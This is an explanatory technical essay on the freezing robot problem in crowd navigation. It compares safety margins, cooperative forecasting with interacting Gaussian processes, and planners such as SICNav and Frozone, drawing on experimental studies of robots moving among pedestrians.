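A safety filter can prevent every collision in a test and still leave many trips unfinished, as Hu's worst-case filter did in traffic that did not yield. Most planners that keep their distance from forecast positions have similar trouble in dense crowds. Trautman and Krause (2010) studied this freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*, and counted unnecessary detours as well as stops. They argued that better forecasts of each person would not solve it, because the forecasts leave out how people make room for one another and for the robot.

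### How a crowd closes every route

The clearance constraint surrounds each forecast position with a disc of radius r + m that the robot's centre must not enter. When two forecast positions are less than 2(r + m) apart, their discs overlap and the robot cannot pass between them. As the crowd grows denser, the overlapping discs form chains that eventually block every route.

If people stand at random positions in a large area, this point comes at about 0.36/(r + m)² people per square metre, according to percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered shapes link up. The table uses the combined radius of 0.6 m and the margins from the two-person scene.

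| Rule for the margin | Margin | Density at which routes close |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 m | 1.0 per m² |
| Gaussian, 5% for each pair (no guarantee for the plan) | 0.49 m | 0.30 per m² |
| Conformal, whole trajectory scored at once | 0.81 m | 0.18 per m² |
| Gaussian, 5% split over 40 pairs | 0.91 m | 0.16 per m² |
| Conformal, 5% split over 20 steps | 1.10 m | 0.12 per m² |

These densities are rough because the calculation ignores the crowd's movement. Moving people open new gaps, but margins that cover more than two people would also have to be larger. Even so, the smallest margin in the table lowers the limit by 70%.

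Longer plans make this worse. Trautman (2012), in a doctoral thesis at Caltech, describes an "uncertainty explosion" in forecasts that assume constant velocity. There are no measurements of future steps to correct the forecast, so the uncertainty grows with each step. For example, an error in a person's measured speed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s alone adds a position error with a standard deviation of 0.8 m to the forecast four seconds ahead.

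### Why perfect forecasts are not enough

Suppose a planner knew exactly where everyone would walk. Let z be people's future paths, f the robot's path and J the cost, which includes the length of the path and penalties for collisions. A policy π that has to act without this knowledge cannot do better on average than a planner that has it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,E_z\big[J(\pi,z)\big]\ \ge\ E_z\Big[\min_f J(f,z)\Big].$$

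Trautman and Patel use this bound in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory* to explain why even an optimal planner can freeze. As more people fill a fixed area, less space remains for the robot's path, so the right-hand side rises. Better forecasts can bring the left-hand side closer to the right-hand side, but never below it.

For example, suppose the two people in the earlier scene stand only 1 m apart. Even with perfect forecasts and no margin, the robot needs 1.2 m, so it finds no way through. But if a person approached, the two would probably step aside a little. The forecasts are correct only if the robot stays away. Trautman gives a similar example in which people walking shoulder to shoulder force the robot to go around the whole group, even when they would let it pass.

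Trautman and Krause go further in their abstract, writing that individual forecasts and their uncertainty "have little to do with" freezing. The bound supports this only for crowds that leave too little free space, where freezing is unavoidable. At lower densities, the margin matters a great deal, as the table above shows. Trautman also notes that a robot with small forecast uncertainty can move well through a sparse crowd.

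Trautman and Patel reject planners that assume everyone will give way to the robot. They argue that this assumption treats the crowd as something the robot can control, which would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

### Forecasting people and the robot together

Trautman and Krause instead treat the robot as another member of the crowd. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves, in this case possible paths, and each new observation narrows it. The method multiplies these separate forecasts by a term ψ that makes close encounters less likely:

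$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)=\frac1Z\,\psi\prod_i p(f_i\mid z_i),\qquad \psi=\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\Big(1-\alpha\,e^{-\|f_i(\tau)-f_j(\tau)\|/(2h^2)}\Big).$$

The symbol z stands for the observations so far, i and j run over the people and the robot, τ runs over the time steps, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter h sets how far apart the agents tend to stay, and α sets how strong that tendency is.

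Suppose the robot passes between the two people who stand 1 m apart, with α = 1 and h = 0.5. If nobody moves, the robot's centre is 0.5 m from each of theirs, so the robot touches both people. Each person contributes a factor of 0.63 at each time step, and the product over two people and three steps is 0.06. If both people step 0.3 m aside, the factor is 0.80 and the product is 0.26. Stepping aside is then twice as likely as standing still in the joint forecast, even if it is half as likely in the separate forecasts.

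The planner samples paths for every agent, including the robot, weights each combination of paths by ψ, and finds the most probable one. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then repeats the calculation with new observations.

This method has no risk level δ. The planner follows the most probable outcome, in which people usually cooperate. If they don't, the robot has to rely on replanning.

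### The cafeteria study

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of the method during lunch in a Caltech cafeteria. A wheeled robot drove 6 m through the crowd at up to 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked people, and the planner received the positions of the five most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the team completed 488 of about 800 attempted runs.

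They compared five ways of controlling the robot:

- The basic cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes with one known goal for each person.
- The multiple-goal version also considered which food station each person might visit next, and when they would arrive.
- The non-cooperative planner used the same multiple-goal forecasts but left out the interaction term.
- The reactive planner drove straight towards the goal at the highest speed that passed a collision test. It looked half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop.
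- Human operators drove the robot by remote control.

A run counted as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within 1 m of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, compared with 28% for the basic cooperative planner and 19% for the multiple-goal version.

These averages exaggerate the difference, because the cooperative planners had a larger share of their runs in thin crowds. The last column below applies each planner's unsafe rate at each density to the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowd densities.

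| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, with the same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Basic cooperative | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Multiple-goal cooperative | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

With this adjustment, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe about twice as often as the multiple-goal planner, down from more than three times as often. The adjusted figures are rough because some densities had fewer than ten runs, but cooperation still has a large advantage.

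The reactive planner comes closest to a pessimistic safety constraint. It was always safe by design, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped and waited for the crowd to thin. It could not steer around anyone, so a cautious planner that can steer might not freeze at that density.

### What the cafeteria study can show

Trautman and colleagues report that the multiple-goal planner performed comparably with human operators near one person per square metre. It did so in travel time, but not in safety: all five of its runs in the two densest groups were unsafe. They also report that all the autonomous planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), claims comparable performance only up to densities nearing 0.8.

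The density scale may also differ from those in other studies. Trautman and colleagues normalised density so that the densest crowd, which they describe as shoulder to shoulder, had a value of 1. That value may not mean one person per square metre, since people can stand much closer together than that.

Many of the non-cooperative planner's failures happened near walls. Its forecasts showed no free space in the middle of the crowd, so the planner tried to creep along the edge, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. The unsafe rate therefore includes dangers to the robot as well as to people.

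An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot for emergency stops, and Trautman and colleagues think this probably influenced the crowd. They tried to keep conditions the same for every planner, but people may still behave differently around an unsupervised robot. The results are also weak evidence about faster machines or people in a hurry, because the robot was slow and the tests took place in a university cafeteria.

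### People who do not make way

Samavi, Han and colleagues (2023) object in *SICNav* that people do not always cooperate. On a packed pavement, for example, pedestrians may compete for space.

Later evidence supports the objection. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 people moved blocks between tables while a robot crossed the same 3.5 by 3.5 m space. The researchers measured how much each side changed its motion to avoid a collision, with positive scores for avoidance and negative scores for moving further into the conflict. At the French site, the robot scored 0.18 and people scored 0.02. At the American site, the robot scored 0.03 and people scored −0.04. The American robot weighed 24.5 kg and the French one 227 kg. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore,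 but the sites also differed in other ways.

One predictor in the study assumed that people and the robot would equally share the work of avoiding each other. Its average forecast error was 0.95 m in France and 1.51 m in the United States, a much larger gap than for any other predictor. A robot that counts on cooperation can therefore forecast people's motion less accurately where people cooperate less.

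SICNav plans with a model of people's reactions but states its safety constraints explicitly. The model is ORCA, in which each person chooses the velocity v closest to their preferred velocity that avoids collisions. The planner solves

$$\min_{u}\ \text{cost}(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|p_k-y_{k,j}\|\ge d_j,\qquad v_{k,j}=\arg\min_{v\in V_{k,j}}\|v-v^{\text{pref}}_{k,j}\|^2 ,$$

where y is a person's forecast position, d is the required distance, and V is the set of velocities that ORCA allows that person. This set depends on the robot's motion, so the forecast changes with every plan the robot considers. To solve everything at once, the software replaces each person's choice with the equations that an optimal choice must satisfy.

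Samavi and colleagues ran 500 random scenes in which simulated people followed a crowd model other than ORCA. The table shows the results with five people. The first two planners have the same objective and constraints and differ only in their forecasts.

| Planner | Average time | Collision frequency | Freezing frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICNav, without knowing people's goals | 5.1 s | 0.02 | 0.01 |
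| Same planner, constant-velocity forecasts | 7.3 s | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reactive planner | 20.8 s | 0.01 | 0.14 |

Modelling reactions reduced delays, collisions and freezing together. The reactive planner had the fewest collisions but took four times as long as SICNav.

The team also made 80 runs with a real robot and one to three people in a laboratory. With three people, the robot spent an average of 0.36 seconds too close to someone when it used SICNav and 0.77 seconds when it used constant-velocity forecasts. With one or two people, it spent slightly more time too close with SICNav than with constant-velocity forecasts.

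In one demonstration, two people deliberately walked at the robot, and SICNav wrongly forecast that they would go around it. The robot replanned ten times a second and backed away until the people stopped. Samavi and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast is harmless as long as the robot can avoid people for one more step. That requires free space behind the robot and people who are not much faster than it is.

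SICNav therefore addresses only part of the objection. Its constraints apply to people who react as in the ORCA model, where everyone helps to avoid collisions. The software also softens the constraints with slack variables. A stricter design could use the expected cooperation to choose a route, but let the robot advance only while it can still stop or retreat if nobody moves.

### Avoiding places where the robot might freeze

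A robot can also try to stay out of places where it is likely to get stuck. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, do this with a depth camera and without assuming that people will cooperate:

1. The software picks out the people whose motion is bringing them closer to the robot.
2. It forecasts where each of them will be after a short time.
3. It draws the smallest convex shape that contains these positions and treats it as a potential freezing zone.
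4. If the robot is heading into the zone and would come too close to someone, it turns away by the smallest suitable angle. Where possible, it passes behind the nearest person.

The system switches to a learned collision-avoidance policy when crowd density exceeds one person per square metre. The convex shape is pessimistic because it includes the space between people even when the gap is wide enough for the robot to pass through.

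Sathyamoorthy and colleagues measured freezing only in scenes with a single pedestrian. When a simulated pedestrian walked towards the robot from 3 m away and stopped in front of it, Frozone never froze and three other planners froze every time. In a corridor with 15 people, Frozone completed 60% of its runs and a standard reactive planner completed 40%. In two other crowd scenes, the best competing planner did as well as Frozone or slightly better. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot eliminate freezing unless people cooperate.

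*HiCrowd* (2026) has the robot follow a group of people heading towards the robot's goal, while a separate short-term controller avoids collisions. This can work in a busy corridor, but not where nobody is going that way.

A robot can also become less cautious as the crowd grows. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) trains a policy with a penalty for coming close to people, and reduces the penalty per person in dense crowds so that the total does not outweigh progress towards the goal. In simulations with up to 21 people in a 3 by 3 m area, the robot reached its goal in more than 99% of runs, and in 86% of runs it did so without a collision. It froze much less often than ORCA, but a collision in roughly one run out of seven would be unacceptable for most robots that work among people.

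Zhang and colleagues also list the highest densities in earlier tests of learned crowd policies. Most of the controlled tests used 0.4 people per square metre or fewer, and several used only 0.1. Yao and colleagues simulated a crowd of 20 people at a density of 0.14. Good completion rates in such tests are weak evidence that a robot won't freeze in a dense crowd.

### Do better forecasts reduce the cost?

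In theory, better forecasts should help any planner that sizes its margins from forecast errors. In the original two-person scene, the Gaussian margin of 0.91 m keeps the robot from passing through the 2.5 m gap. If the standard deviation of the errors fell from 0.3 to 0.2 m, the margin would shrink to 0.60 m and the robot could pass.

Experiments have not found such a clear benefit. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, put different predictors into the same MPC planner on a robot that balances on a ball. One was S-GAN, a neural network that generates possible paths, and another assumed constant velocity. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 m room in three situations:

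- Three people walked naturally between the corners.
- One person walked straight ahead and left all the avoidance to the robot.
- One person crossed the room, then suddenly turned back.

Each version had 20 trials in the first situation and 10 in each of the others. With 20 sampled paths per forecast, S-GAN had an average error of 0.26 m in the first situation, compared with 0.39 m for constant velocity. S-GAN was also more accurate in the other two situations. Yet there was no statistically significant difference in the robot's closest distance to people or its travel time.

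The accuracy advantage may be smaller than it looks. Poddar and colleagues' plots for recorded and simulated data show the error of the best sampled path, which the robot cannot identify in advance. If the laboratory figures use the same measure, they overstate how much the planner could gain. With a single sample, S-GAN beat constant velocity only in the first situation. The trials were also too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

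At their two sites, Stratton and colleagues tested a planner with four different predictors, and a version that ignored people. Lower forecast error did not lead to higher productivity, and people and the team as a whole completed slightly fewer tasks per second when the error was lower. The robot that ignored people visited its goals fastest, and the one that assumed everyone would stand still was the slowest. The robots moved at no more than 0.3 m/s, so people could easily step out of the way. Ignoring people would be far more dangerous at higher speeds.

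Average error also doesn't show which mistakes matter. If a predictor underestimates someone's speed, the robot may try to pass in front and block their path, while an equally large error in another direction may have no effect. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error differed widely in how well they captured speed and direction.

*Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) compared a neural predictor with a constant-velocity predictor on a delivery robot. Each predictor was run once in each of ten staged scenes, and the results were mixed.

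| Pedestrians | Predictor | Average forecast error | Closest distance | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neural | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | 14.8 s |
| 1 | Constant velocity | 1.66 m | 0.31 m | 18.8 s |
| 2 | Neural | 0.56 m | 0.30 m | 24.8 s |
| 2 | Constant velocity | 0.75 m | 0.22 m | 19.8 s |
| 3 | Neural | 0.56 m | 0.26 m | 21.2 s |
| 3 | Constant velocity | 0.94 m | 0.19 m | 18.7 s |

With the neural predictor, the robot gave people more room in every group of scenes, but its trips were faster only when there was one pedestrian. Aslam and colleagues attribute the delays to broader, more cautious forecasts, but the neural forecasts they measured had a much smaller spread than the constant-velocity ones. Each group had only three or four scenes, so the differences in trip time could also be due to chance.

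None of these three studies calibrated its margins to each predictor's errors. Poddar and colleagues and Stratton and colleagues penalised closeness to people, while Aslam and colleagues required a fixed distance from a single forecast path. Better forecasts could therefore still help planners whose margins shrink as forecasts improve, but the results show that switching to a more accurate predictor is not enough by itself.

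### What a stopped robot does to other people

A robot that stops for safety in a busy passage can slow the people behind it, which makes the crowd denser and leaves the robot even less room to move. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues use a model in which a pedestrian's walking speed in a crowd depends on the square of the free space ahead. Once someone has slowed below their preferred speed, halving that space cuts their speed to a quarter.

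People may also not understand why the robot has stopped. Trautman and colleagues note that people cannot tell whether a stopped robot is switched off or waiting for them. Their cooperative robot instead turned on the spot while it searched for a way through, which made its intention easier to read. Turning didn't always help, since one customer kept stepping in front of the robot as it turned.

At the American site in the study by Stratton and colleagues, the robot sometimes got stuck next to a table that a participant needed. People reached around the robot to place their blocks, so they repeatedly came uncomfortably close to it, which a safety margin is meant to prevent.

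Caution can also benefit some people while burdening others. Stratton and colleagues found that people walked faster when the robot took longer, less direct paths. At the French site, faster and more direct robot motion was associated with greater discomfort. A detour that delays the robot may therefore save time for everyone else, while a stop in the wrong place delays them all.

Where the robot stops also affects how much it obstructs people. A robot 0.7 m wide that stops in the middle of a 2 m corridor leaves 0.65 m on each side, barely enough for one person. If it stops against the wall, it leaves 1.3 m on the other side, enough for two people to pass each other.

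Staged trials cannot show how often delivery robots or robotaxis stop unnecessarily in everyday service. A count of stopped vehicles would show this only if it included the cause of each stop, because a broken sensor or a lost connection can also stop a vehicle.
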